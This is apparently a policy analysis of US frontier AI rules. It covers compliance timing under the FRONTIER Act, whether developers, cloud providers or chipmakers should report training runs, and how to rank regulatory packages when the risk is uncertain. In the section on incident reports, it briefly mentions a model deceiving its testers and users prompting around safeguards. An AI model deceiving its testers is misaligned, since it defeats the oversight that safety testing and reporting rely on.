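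This evidence supports a short lead time for companies that already have safety staff and written procedures. If each such company could prepare to comply for $1 million in three months or $800,000 in a year, delaying the duties from month 3 to month 12 would save the eight developers $7.6 million but give up $34 million in harm reduction. Anthropic's and Google's experience can't show how long a developer with no safety staff would need, so an agency would have to ask the companies that a federal rule would newly cover.

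### Starting with the cheapest duties

An agency can set different dates for different duties. Incident reporting is cheap to set up, so delaying it saves little. Suppose a reporting procedure costs each of the eight developers $100,000 to set up in three months or $60,000 in a year. Moving the compliance date from month 3 to month 12 would save $320,000 in total. The delay would cost more than it saves if reporting would lower the yearly chance of a $1.65 billion accident by even 0.03 percentage points.

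The FRONTIER Act has no grace period for incident reports, but the main duty depends on a reporting channel that Commerce has 180 days to create. A developer that discovered a theft of its model in the second month would have nowhere to send the 72-hour report. Commerce could set up a temporary channel within days, since a secure address and a form would be enough for so few companies. The Act also requires developers to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours about an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That duty needs no new channel, so it could begin at once.

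The bill's duty to report on new models begins at enactment, which is reasonable for plainly new models but harder to justify for changes to existing ones. A new feature counts as a substantial modification if it requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk, but Commerce has 180 days to write the criteria. Until then, developers would have to guess which updates need a report and would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for guessing wrong. Congress could start the duty immediately for new models and wait for the criteria before extending it to modified ones.

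Audits should begin after a developer has had time to put its framework into practice. Under the bill, a large developer must publish its framework and hire its first auditor by the same deadline. An auditor hired that day would have a finished document to read but no record of whether the company had followed it. If the audit began six or 12 months later, it would cost about the same, and the auditor could check what the company had done, such as whether it had tested a model before release.

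### Whether there are enough auditors

If there are few auditors, a short deadline raises prices or leaves some developers unable to comply. Suppose three qualified firms have one team each, and an audit takes three months. They would need nine months to audit eight developers, and 30 months to audit the 28 developers covered by a cutoff of 10^25 operations in the earlier example. A compliance date that works for one cutoff can therefore be impossible for another, so an agency has to analyse the date and the cutoff together.

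The bill's requirements probably shrink the supply of auditors further. An auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. A licensed verifier must also show that it is independent of the AI industry, which employs many of the people who know how to do the work.

There is little public evidence on how many firms would qualify. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports Representative Josh Gottheimer's claim that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He was promoting his own bill for such reviews, and an auditor who checks whether a company followed its safety plan may not need a clearance. At the event Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, said lawmakers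 first have to define what an audit would measure and which standards companies have to meet. Nobody can judge which firms are qualified until lawmakers have done this.

The FRONTIER Act addresses the shortage of verifiers by tying the compliance date to their supply. But the compliance period starts for every very large developer at once, as soon as Commerce licenses one verifier with room for one client. If there were four such developers and no other verifier joined the market within the year, three of them could not comply. A better trigger would be enough licensed capacity for every developer covered. The rule would also need a final date, so that Commerce could not postpone the duty forever by licensing too few firms.

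GAO would have to report to Congress every year on the number and capacity of the verifiers. The first report would be due a year after enactment, the same day by which large developers must hire ordinary auditors, but it would not have to cover those auditors. Congress could ask for a report on both groups six months earlier, when it could still change the hiring deadline.

### Larger developers first

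Agencies often give small firms more time to comply. For frontier AI, another reason to do so is that the largest developers may pose most of the danger and already have most of the required procedures.

In the earlier case where danger is concentrated, the two developers with models above 10^27 operations account for $33 million of the yearly harm reduction, and the other six for $12.4 million. If the two start after three months and the six after 12, with the same set-up costs per developer as before, the total cost over 24 months with constant risk is about $54 million, compared with $69 million for the best single date. With doubling risk, the figures are $60 million and $74 million. Staggering lowers the total because it gives extra time only to the developers whose delay adds little harm.

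The FRONTIER Act does roughly the opposite. Its lightest duties begin first, and the verification duty, which applies only to the biggest companies, begins last. Some of the delay in verification is unavoidable because Commerce has to license the verifiers. But the biggest companies could publish their frameworks and register well before the end of the first year, so Congress could give them six months to do so and keep the one-year deadline for other developers.

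Newcomers have less time to comply than companies already in the market. A developer that first qualifies as large in 2030 would have 90 days to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register. That is usually enough, because a company can see its three-year spending total approaching $1 billion. A lab at $800 million whose total rises by $40 million a month would have about five months' warning before the 90 days began. But a merger could make a developer large immediately, since the test counts affiliates. An agency could allow more time after a merger without delaying the duties for anyone else.

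### Older models and training runs under way

The EU gives developers two extra years to comply for models released before 2 August 2025, which can save money. A developer may have kept poor records of an older model's training data, and reconstructing them has little value if the company withdraws the model a few months later. The argument is weaker for open-weight models, because people can keep using their copies indefinitely.

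A later date for older models also gives developers a reason to release new ones early. A company might launch two weeks sooner to avoid $1 million of testing, leaving the public with an untested model. There is some evidence that this incentive is weak. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, although launching six days earlier would have given it two more years to comply with the European duties. But this is only one launch, and OpenAI had little to gain by hurrying because enforcement was still a year away.

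If the rule exempts models released before the compliance date, long notice gives developers more opportunity to avoid the duties. A frontier training run takes about 100 days, so a developer with 12 months' notice could plan, train and release an entire model before the date, while one with three months' notice could only hurry a model that was already nearly finished. An agency should therefore give long notice only if the rule also covers older models.

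The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids the problem for large developers, because their frameworks must apply to all their frontier models. The reporting requirement for new models leaves a small gap, because a model released the day before enactment would need no report until its developer substantially modified it.

The bill also covers training runs already under way. Suppose a run starts 30 days before enactment and ends 70 days after it. The developer can still report a theft of the model's parameters, and can write the release report in time because that duty arises only at launch. But it can't go back and choose safer training data or protect the model during the 30 days before enactment. Duties to plan before training should therefore apply only to runs that begin after the compliance date, while duties on security, incidents and release can also apply to current runs.

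OMB made a similar distinction when it introduced Circular A-4. According to the memorandum from Bolten, the circular applied to draft proposed rules that agencies submitted after 31 December 2003, but to draft final rules only after 31 December 2004. OMB presumably allowed another year for final rules because agencies had already done much of the analysis for them. However, if a proposal was subject to the circular, the final rule was too, even if the agency submitted it before 2005. A transition for training runs could be much shorter, because most runs end within a few months.

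### When the government is late

Congress can make a statute binding on the day the president signs it, but an agency usually has to wait before its regulations take effect. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires 30 days between publication and the effective date. For a major rule, the Congressional Review Act generally requires 60 days after the agency has both published the rule and reported it to Congress. Both acts let an agency move faster if it has good cause.

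The steps before publication take longer. Under Executive Order 12866, OIRA can spend up to 90 days reviewing a proposed rule and another 90 on the final one, and the public should usually have at least 60 days to comment. If each review took 90 days and the comment period lasted 60, these steps would take 240 days, not counting the time Commerce needs to write the rule. If Commerce missed the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline and published its requirements for frameworks on day 240, developers would have 125 days before their deadline on day 365. Europe's code of practice came out late and left developers even less time.

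When the government misses a deadline, the bill's fixed date for frameworks forces developers to hurry, while its open-ended date for verifiers makes the public wait longer for protection. Missed deadlines would also hurt the public under Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which would require a government review before each release of a covered model. MeriTalk reports that the review could last 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, and that a developer could release its model if the government did not finish in time. For frameworks, a fair compromise would be a deadline of one year after enactment or 120 days after Commerce publishes its requirements, whichever is later, but never more than 18 months after enactment.

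The bill's 180-day wait for threshold increases is odd by comparison, because developers don't need six months to prepare for the end of a requirement. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require 30 days' notice for a rule that relieves a restriction. The wait still has some value because the Under Secretary may be unable to lower a threshold after raising it. If new evidence of danger appeared during the 180 days, the agency could try to withdraw the increase before it took effect.

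## Should developers, cloud providers or chipmakers carry the duty?

All calculations so far are based on developers carrying the duties. Congress could place some duties on cloud providers that rent out chips, or on the companies that make and sell them. Since 2024 the Commerce Department has issued or proposed rules for all three groups, but none is in operation today.

### Finding the party that can prevent harm most cheaply

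The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimize the sum of the harm from accidents and the cost of preventing them. It can often come close by making the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, meaning the party that can prevent the accident for the least money. In 1972 he and Jon Hirschoff added knowledge to the test by asking who is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison.

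The duty should fall on the party that brings the total of remaining harm and compliance costs lowest, even if another party is cheaper to regulate. Suppose unsafe models cause $60 million in expected harm a year. Duties on eight developers cost $8 million a year and prevent $45 million of harm, as in the earlier example, so remaining harm and compliance costs total $23 million. Duties on four cloud providers cost only $2 million but prevent $10 million of harm, for a total of $52 million. Developers are the better choice even though regulating them costs four times as much. If the cloud duties prevented another $5 million of harm on top of what the developers' duties prevent, imposing both would be better still, because the total would fall to $20 million.

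Companies can also pass a duty on by contract. If the law made cloud providers responsible for unsafe models, they would require testing in their rental agreements, and developers would still do the tests. The country would then pay for negotiating and policing those agreements as well as for the tests.

Reinier Kraakman's article *Gatekeepers* (1986) sets four conditions for when it makes sense to regulate a gatekeeper, a third party that can stop misconduct by refusing to cooperate, as an accountant does by refusing to sign false accounts. Penalties on the wrongdoer must be too weak to deter the misconduct, and the gatekeeper must have too little reason of its own to refuse. The gatekeeper must also be able to stop the misconduct reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks for a more willing partner. Finally, the law must be able to make the gatekeeper look for misconduct at a reasonable cost.

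The gatekeeper argument supports cloud duties mainly for developers that the government can't find or can't punish. Penalties are unlikely to be too weak to deter a company like Google, because it has large US assets that a court could reach. They are much weaker against a foreign developer with no American assets, or a start-up that would go bankrupt before it paid a large fine.

### How the three parties compare

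The developer counts below are the earlier estimates for a 10^26 cutoff in 2026 and 2029.

| | Developer | Cloud provider | Chipmaker or seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | High: training data, test results, intended uses | Low: chips, hours, network traffic | Very low: the buyer and the number of chips |
| Ability to act | Can retrain, restrict or withhold the model | Can cut off computing, but can't recall a copied model | Can refuse a sale, with little control afterwards |
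| Firms to supervise | About 5 to 16 | Four dominate; over 1,800 if every possible reseller counts | A few designers, many resellers |
| Cost to uninvolved customers | Low | High if providers check everyone, low if they check only the largest renters | High if every chip needs a new feature |
| Ease of moving abroad | Moderate: can train elsewhere but still wants American customers | High: customers can rent from foreign companies | Low for designers, though smugglers can move finished chips |

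An agency should compare developers, cloud providers and chipmakers separately for each duty, rather than turn these entries into points and add them up. For example, large cloud providers are easy to supervise because there are only four of them, but that doesn't make them any better at testing a model they can't examine.

Chipmakers are the easiest to supervise but know the least about how their chips are used. In the first section's example, about 29,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. Over five years the same chips could complete 18 such runs, but the seller would know only about the sale.

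### What a cloud provider can and can't see

Cloud providers meter their customers to bill them, so they know how many chips each one rents, which type, and for how long. They can usually also see how much data passes between the chips. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that providers can use this information, most of which they already have, to estimate how many operations a job used and tell whether it was large-scale training. They say providers can also protect the systems they host, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce rules by cutting off violators.

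A cloud provider can only estimate a customer's computing use from the number of chips rented and the length of the rental. A customer that rents 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days could use at most about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, the total would be 6.2 × 10^25, which is below the usual cutoff. The provider would have good reason to ask about the run, but to determine whether it crossed the cutoff, the provider would need better data on how heavily the chips were used, or the customer's own count.

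A large bill doesn't prove that the customer was training a model either. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that answering users of a popular model can take several orders of magnitude more computing than training it. Network traffic helps distinguish the two, because chips that train a model together exchange results constantly, whereas separate copies of a finished model can answer users without communicating. The difference is less clear with reinforcement learning, because much of the work is running copies of the model on tasks, which looks a lot like answering users.

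A cloud provider can't tell from its usage meters what a model is for, what data it was trained on, or what it can do. Two training runs of the same size could produce a customer-service assistant and a model expert at hacking. Inspecting the customer's files might help, but it would expose trade secrets, often to a competitor, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out chips and also develop their own models.

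### The January 2024 proposal for cloud providers

The Commerce Department tried to make cloud companies gatekeepers with *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, which its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published on 29 January 2024. It covered every American company that rents out basic computing services, including resellers.

Most of the proposal was about identifying customers. Providers would have collected each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and verified the identity of foreign customers. They would have kept records of those checks for two years after a customer last used or closed the account. They would also have had to make their foreign resellers run similar programmes, and to drop within 30 days any reseller that failed to do so.

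Separately, a provider had 15 days to report a training run to Commerce if it knew, or had good reason to know, that a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could assist cyberattacks. The report would give the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates and the type of chip. Commerce left the technical definition of a large model for later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* noted that the wording could cover every sufficiently large model. A provider that adopted approved security practices could be exempted from the identity checks but would still have to report these training runs.

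Providers could have filled in most of the report from their bills and contracts. But they would also have had to describe how the model's parameters would be protected, and any incident of unauthorised access to parameters or source code in the past four years. Normally only the developer would know this, so providers would have been passing on answers they couldn't check. The Bureau expected a report to take 20 minutes on average, which seems much too short for questions like these.

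The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated the whole proposal's annualised cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The upper figure is more than 600 times the lower one, mainly because the Bureau didn't know how many firms it would regulate. It counted 25 core providers in its low estimate and added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers in its high one, even though it thought most of them didn't resell cloud services. The average cost per firm varied much less, from about $11,000 to $93,000.

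The estimate of Commerce's own costs appears to contain an arithmetic error. The Bureau estimates that reviewing 500 notifications would cost $409,200, with two employees each spending ten hours per notification at $102.30 an hour. Those numbers multiply to $1,023,000.

Commerce said it lacked the data to put a dollar value on the benefits and did no break-even analysis. To cover its cost by preventing the $1.65 billion accident used in earlier sections, the rule would have had to lower the yearly chance of one by 0.016 percentage points at the low cost estimate, or by 10.4 points at the high one. That comparison is a little unfair to the rule, because most of the money would have gone on identity checks aimed at ordinary cybercrime. But Commerce combined the cost of the AI reports with the cost of handling resellers' paperwork, so readers can't tell whether the AI reports would have been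 worthwhile by themselves. OMB advises agencies to analyse distinct provisions separately to avoid this problem.

Commerce also considered few alternatives. One was issuing no rule, which the president's orders did not allow. Another was exempting small firms, which Commerce rejected because attackers could then use those firms. It did not analyse a version limited to customers who rent very large numbers of chips.

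In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a duty for cloud providers modeled on the know-your-customer rules that require banks to check who their clients are and report suspicious ones. Providers would verify customers who use more than a threshold amount of computing power, keep records, and tell the government about high-risk cases. Officials would set the threshold with the industry and keep it up to date.

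A compute threshold would greatly reduce the cost of checking customers. The Bureau estimated that identifying a customer and keeping the records would take 20 minutes. For a provider with a million foreign customers, that is about 333,000 hours, or $33 million at $100 an hour. If only 50 of those customers rented enough chips to train a frontier model, the provider could spend 100 hours investigating each of them for $500,000. The narrower scheme would not cover hackers who rent a single server, so it could replace only the AI part of the proposal.

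Commerce summarised objections from 21 comments on a 2021 notice about the identity checks, not AI. Some commenters thought skilled attackers would evade the checks. Others warned that the threat of orders barring certain foreign customers would send business to foreign cloud companies. The proposal also had a loophole, because it didn't treat an American company's foreign subsidiary as an American provider. A developer could have signed a contract with the subsidiary, and the parent company might have owed a report only if the subsidiary counted as its reseller.

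President Biden left office before Commerce had finished the rule, and its two parts now have different legal standing. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the training reports. A later order in the Federal Register mentions that revocation but lists Executive Order 13984, the 2021 basis for the identity checks, without mentioning that it was revoked. Commerce could probably still require providers to identify foreign customers, but it would need a new legal basis for the AI reports.

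### Developers and large clusters

In September 2024 Commerce proposed requiring reports from owners of very large computing clusters, as well as the quarterly reports from developers described earlier. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), a cluster counted if it could perform at least 10^20 operations a second and its machines were connected at 300 gigabits a second or faster. The order behind the proposal required owners to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

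The legal basis strongly influenced who carried the duty. According to the Federal Register notice, Commerce based the September proposal on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from American companies about their ability to support national defence. The January proposal relied on emergency powers against foreign threats. Commerce therefore asked American developers about themselves and cloud providers about foreigners, without comparing the costs of the two approaches. The Defense Production Act's information powers also help explain why Commerce asked for safety test results in the September proposal but did not require any tests.

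The two proposals would have overlapped very little. An American developer would have reported its own run, and a foreign developer renting American chips would have appeared in its provider's report. The direct duty would have taken far less work. Commerce expected that initially setting up the cloud identity programmes would take about 245,000 hours, 49 times the 5,000 hours a year it estimated for developers and cluster owners. Even if the trade groups were right that 5,000 hours was much too low, the gap would probably have remained large, because the cloud proposal covered so many more firms and customers.

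The other main objection was to the thresholds, which Omaar warned could miss capable models. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, still listed the reporting rule as unfinished in November 2024. Two months later, the revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the rule's mandate.

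The cluster threshold was too high to catch a developer that failed to report. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so a cluster needs around 100,000 of them to reach 10^20. Such a cluster would finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days at 40% of its top speed. A developer willing to wait 100 days would need only 29,000 chips, less than a third of the reporting threshold. The definition is also ambiguous by a factor of two unless Commerce specifies the type of operation, because the same chip performs about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers.

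### The Senate bill that covered everyone

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) would have given a separate task to each party in the supply chain. Senator Mitt Romney introduced it with four colleagues on 19 December 2024. It would have created a Commerce Department office to oversee models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations, were available to American users, and were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology and cyber operations.

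- Owners of a "covered data center", a single site able to perform 10^20 operations a second, would report its location and owner.
- Cloud providers and sellers of advanced chips would identify their foreign customers, ask where they would use the product, and report those that might threaten national security.
- Developers would follow federal standards for testing and for protecting their models.
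- Anyone releasing a covered model would first run an official evaluation and send in the results. The office could take 90 days to review the model and could prohibit its release.

The U.S. Senate bill divides the duty according to what each party knows. A chip seller can ask where its chips are going, and the bill does not expect it to judge a model. But the bill has gaps. A company with two sites, each capable of 6 × 10^19 operations a second, would own no covered data centre, although the two together would exceed the threshold. Cloud providers would not have to report training runs as such, so the office would depend on developers to report them.

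The bill also set much heavier penalties for developers, who could go to prison for up to ten years for knowingly releasing a prohibited model. Every party faced fines of up to $1 million a day, a severe penalty for a data centre owner who only failed to file an address. The bill expired when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, 15 days after its introduction.

### Duties on chips

The Biden administration's last attempt, the Commerce Department's January 2025 Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, worked through chip exports. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to almost any country, with broad exceptions for 18 close partners. It limited most other countries by default to roughly 50,000 of the leading chips over three years. Cloud companies could get general permission to build data centres abroad if they met security conditions and kept most of their computing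 in the United States and partner countries. The rule also controlled exports of the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The biggest potential cost was lost chip sales, which paperwork estimates leave out. But when chips are scarce, that cost is much smaller than the value of the blocked orders, because the chipmaker can sell to other buyers. If the limits blocked a $3 billion order (100,000 chips at $30,000 each) and the chipmaker then sold the same chips to others for $2,000 less each, it would lose only $200 million. The 2003 Circular A-4 focuses on effects on people in the United States, so an agency would report the foreign buyers' losses separately.

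Nvidia and Oracle objected that other countries would turn to Chinese suppliers, and the European Commission complained that the rule treated some EU member states worse than others. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

Bills on chip location would give sellers a continuing duty after the sale. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 and a bipartisan group introduced in the House soon after, would require export-controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location. Sellers would have to tell Commerce if they learned that a chip had gone somewhere unauthorized or been tampered with.

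One way to check a chip's location is to have a trusted server send it a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Because the signal has to travel both ways, a reply that arrives after ten milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. That is accurate enough to show that a chip sold to a buyer in Malaysia is not in northern China, provided nobody has extracted the chip's secret key.

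Location checks are a sensible response to smuggling, but they contribute little to a domestic frontier rule. Regulators cannot tell from a chip's location whether it is training a dangerous model or recommending films. A foreign developer can also rent chips that stay in the United States, which is why a separate House bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export controls to remote use.

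### Developers with their own chips, and divided runs

A rule that covered only cloud providers would miss some of the largest developers. Google, Meta and xAI train models in their own data centres, so there is no outside provider to report the training. Congress could treat such a company as its own provider, but the report would then come from the developer, which a cloud-only rule was supposed to avoid regulating.

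The January 2024 proposal did settle a simpler version of this problem. In one of its examples, a company trains a model for a foreign client on its own computers in a building owned by someone else. The company has to report, and the building's owner does not. This is sensible because a landlord who supplies space and electricity knows even less about the run than a cloud provider does.

Developers can also divide a run among providers. If a developer splits 10^26 operations equally among four, each sees only 2.5 × 10^25. Splitting a single pre-training run between distant sites is technically awkward because the chips have to exchange so much data, but splitting the work by stage is easy. A developer could use 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training with one provider, then copy the model to another and use 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total would be 1.1 × 10^26, but neither provider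 would have seen a run above the cutoff.

Officials could catch both cases by making providers report at 10^25 operations and adding up the reports for each customer. But many of the reports would cover customers who weren't training frontier models. At top speed, about 1,200 H100 chips could perform 10^25 operations in 100 days, and many companies rent that many just to run models for their users. The reports would also have to name each customer's real owners, because otherwise a developer could split its rentals among several shell companies. Under the January proposal, a provider would have had to verify foreign individuals who controlled a customer or owned at least 25% of it. Five foreign investors with 20% each could have avoided that check if none of them had control.

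### Who should report what

| | Developers only | Cloud providers only | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and dates of a run | Developer reports | Provider estimates | Both report, and officials compare |
| Safety plans and test results | Developer reports | No reliable source | Developer reports |
| Incidents | Developer reports | Provider reports break-ins to its own systems | Each reports what it finds |
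| Developer that stays silent | Missed | Found if it rents from a covered provider | Found if it rents from a covered provider |
| Developer with its own chips | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| Run divided among providers | Covered | Missed unless the reporting threshold is low | Covered |
| Duplicated work | Little | Little | Size and dates of rented runs |

The duty to test has to stay with the developer. To find out whether a model can help make a weapon, testers need to prompt it in many ways, sometimes with its safeguards switched off, and if it can help, someone has to retrain it. A cloud provider could do this only if the developer handed over the model, and it would have to hire the same kind of experts the developer already employs. An outside auditor can check the developer's work for less than it would cost a cloud provider to repeat it.

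Most incident reports also have to come from developers. A cloud provider might notice an intruder copying files from its servers, and should report that. But it wouldn't know that a model had deceived its testers, or that a user had used prompts to get around the model's safeguards. If both companies saw the same theft, two reports would cost little more than one, and each report would make it harder for the other company to conceal the theft.

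The duplicated reports on rented runs are useful for a similar reason. A developer near the cutoff has an incentive to undercount its operations to stay under it, and officials can compare its figure with the provider's estimate. The provider needs to send only the customer's name, the number and type of chips, and the dates. Questions about security practices and past thefts should go to the developer, which can answer them first-hand.

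An agency would judge the cloud reports by what they add to a rule that already covers developers. Suppose providers file 500 short reports a year at $1,000 each. The reports would cost $500,000 a year and break even if they lowered the yearly chance of the $1.65 billion accident by 0.03 percentage points. They might not achieve even that reduction if every developer above the cutoff is a well-known company that reports honestly. They become worthwhile if there is a real chance that someone trains a dangerous model on rented chips without telling the government. There is little evidence on how likely that is, partly because nobody has had to collect it.

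Providers could also help enforce emergency orders. If Commerce ordered a developer to stop work on a model and the developer refused or couldn't be found, the provider could cut off the developer's access to the chips within minutes. Commerce would need to target such an order carefully, because the same account might be serving millions of people with an unrelated model. The order would achieve much less if the developer had its own data centre, or if copies of the model were already on other people's computers.

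The FRONTIER Act would place all its duties on developers. Executive Order 13984 could still support identity checks, but only on foreign customers, so the government would not know about an American start-up renting 30,000 chips until the start-up chose to report. Congress could close that gap by requiring cloud providers to file a short report whenever any customer, American or foreign, rents enough chips to reach 10^25 operations.

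## How can an agency rank combined options when the risk is so uncertain?

An agency has to choose the cutoff, size test, compliance date and regulated party together, because each choice changes what the others cost and achieve.

Of the 28 invented developers in the earlier comparison of cutoffs, two have models above 10^27 operations, six have models between 10^26 and 10^27, and 20 have models between 10^25 and 10^26. Suppose all eight developers above 10^26 have more than $500 million a year in revenue, but only three of the other 20 do. A cutoff of 10^25 with a $500 million revenue test then binds 11 developers, and a cutoff of 10^26 alone binds eight of those 11. Adding the revenue test to a 10^25 cutoff exempts 17 developers and saves $34 million a year, but adding it to a 10^26 cutoff saves nothing.

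The cost of a lower cutoff also depends on the duties attached to it. Lowering the cutoff from 10^26 to 10^25 costs $40 million a year if the 20 extra developers have the full duties, but only $2 million if each files a $100,000 report instead. An agency that chose the cutoff first, assuming the full duties, might reject 10^25 as too expensive and never consider requiring only the report. The choice of compliance date depends on the cutoff too, because a shortage of auditors delays a broad rule more than a narrow one.

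### From 81 packages to five

The four choices, with three options each, make the 81 packages counted earlier. OMB advises agencies to compare a rule with and without each provision, but when provisions interact, the result can depend on the rest of the package. The revenue test, for example, is worth either zero or $34 million a year, depending on the cutoff. An agency should therefore measure each provision against the packages it might adopt.

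The agency can narrow the 81 options to nine in two steps. Testing has to stay with developers, and the cloud reports described earlier cost only about $500,000 a year, so the agency can set those reports aside and later judge them as an addition to the best package, which leaves 27 options. It can then use the delay formula and the number of auditors to find the best date for each pair of cutoff and size test, which leaves nine.

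The nine pairs bind only five different groups of developers. Suppose the rule has no size test, a test of $1 billion in AI spending over three years, or a test of $500 million in yearly revenue, and that all eight developers above 10^26 pass both tests. A cutoff of 10^27 then binds two developers and a cutoff of 10^26 binds eight, whichever option the agency picks. A cutoff of 10^25 binds 28 developers with no size test, 14 with the spending test (if six of the 20 developers between 10^25 and 10^26 pass it) and 11 with the revenue test.

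All 81 packages assume the same duties, so the agency should add one that varies them. The table below adds a tiered package, in which the 20 smaller developers take a $100,000 screening test and only those that fail have the full duties. The table leaves out the spending test, whose results fall between those of the other two versions at 10^25. All the numbers are invented, and the break-even figures use the $1.65 billion accident.

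| Package | Developers covered | Cost a year | Reduction in yearly accident risk needed to break even | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: full duties above 10^27 | 2 | $2 million | 0.12 percentage points | A model below 10^27 is dangerous |
| Middle: full duties above 10^26 | 8 | $8 million | 0.48 points | Dangerous abilities spread to models below 10^26 |
| Revenue-tested: full duties above 10^25 and $500 million in revenue | 11 | $14 million | 0.85 points | A lab with few sales trains the dangerous model |
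| Tiered: full duties above 10^26, screening test above 10^25 | 28, of which 20 start with the test | $12 million if one developer fails the test | 0.73 points | The test misses a dangerous model |
| Broad: full duties above 10^25 | 28 | $48 million | 2.9 points | Auditors can't keep up, and most of the money goes on harmless models |

The revenue-tested package covers fewer developers than the tiered one, costs more and needs a larger reduction in risk, so the agency can drop it. It would be worth reconsidering if the three high-revenue developers posed most of the danger among the 20, because full duties on those three might then prevent more harm than screening all 20. It would also cost less than the tiered package if more than two developers failed the screening test.

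### Three accounts of the risk

The agency needs to test the remaining four packages against different views of where the danger lies. The first two views below reuse the earlier estimates of harm prevented.

- **Concentrated.** The largest models pose most of the danger. Full duties prevent $33 million a year in expected harm from the two largest developers, $12.4 million from the next six and $4.1 million from the other 20. One of the 20 fails the screening test.
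- **Spreading.** Cheaper models have acquired dangerous abilities, so full duties on the 20 would prevent $49.5 million. Six of them fail the test.
- **Small.** Every package prevents a tenth as much harm as in the concentrated account, and nobody fails the test.

Suppose also that screening the 20, and imposing full duties only on those that fail, prevents 40% as much harm as imposing full duties on all of them. In the spreading account, the tiered package then prevents about $65.2 million in harm ($33 million + $12.4 million + 40% × $49.5 million). It costs $22 million ($8 million for the largest eight developers, $2 million for the tests and $12 million for the six that fail), so its net benefit is $43.2 million.

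The next table gives net benefits in millions of dollars a year. The last column shows the most each package could fall short of the best one in any account.

| Package | Concentrated | Spreading | Small | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 31.0 | 31.0 | 1.3 | 15.9 |
| Middle | 37.4 | 37.4 | −3.5 | 9.5 |
| Tiered | 35.0 | 43.2 | −5.3 | 6.6 |
| Broad | 1.5 | 46.9 | −43.1 | 44.4 |

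A different package wins in each account, and the tiered package never wins.

### Expected value or a tolerable result everywhere

OMB expects agencies to analyze uncertainty more rigorously as the stakes rise. An agency that can't put a dollar value on a benefit should give a physical quantity, such as deaths avoided. If it can't quantify the benefit at all, it should describe the benefit and explain why. It should also disclose the main uncertainties and test how the results change with the key assumptions. For a rule with annual effects of $1 billion or more, OMB asks for a formal analysis using probabilities. A frontier AI rule could easily reach that level, since lowering the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point is worth $1 billion a year. But where the science is too uncertain for probabilities, OMB allows an agency to present separate scenarios, along with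 any evidence about which is most likely.

OMB also tells agencies in general to assume that society is risk-neutral, and to explain any other assumption. A risk-neutral agency treats a 1% chance of losing $1 billion like a certain loss of $10 million, so it picks the package with the highest expected net benefit. If the three accounts are equally likely, the tiered package ranks first at $24.3 million a year, followed by the middle package at $23.8 million. If the concentrated account has a 50% chance and the others 25% each, the middle package ranks first by about $200,000.

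Officials may be unable to defend either set of probabilities, but they can identify which probabilities would change the decision. The tiered package beats the middle one if the chance that the danger is spreading is above about 29%, and loses to it if that chance is below about 24%. The broad package beats the tiered one only if officials are at least 90% sure that the danger is spreading. The narrow package can be the best of the four only if there is at least a 57% chance that the risk is small.

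Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) says cost-benefit analysis has a blind spot where nobody can estimate the probabilities with reasonable confidence. It adds that decision science had no consensus method for uncertain catastrophes but had moved well beyond OMB's "vague guidance" of 2003. That guidance is in force again, so the criticism applies again.

One alternative is to choose the package whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest, a rule that decision theorists call minimax regret. This rule picks the tiered package, which is never more than $6.6 million a year worse than the best choice. A looser version accepts any package within, say, $10 million of the best in every account, which keeps the middle and tiered packages and rejects the other two. Choosing the package with the best worst-case result would favour the narrow one,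 because it is the only package that doesn't lose money when the risk is small.

Minimax regret needs no probabilities, but it gives a far-fetched account as much influence as a likely one. An official who wanted the broad package could add a fourth account in which smaller models are extremely dangerous, and minimax regret might then favor that package. The agency therefore has to justify including each account, which requires some judgment about probability. Expected value is the better main method when officials can defend even rough probability ranges, and the shortfalls are a useful check on it.

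The size of the accident affects the ranking more than either method does. In the concentrated account, the broad package overtakes the tiered one if an accident would cost more than about $24 billion. At $100 billion, the broad package ranks first in both the concentrated and spreading accounts, and the tiered package ranks first when the risk is small. An agency that reported only the $1.65 billion results would hide how much its ranking depends on that figure.

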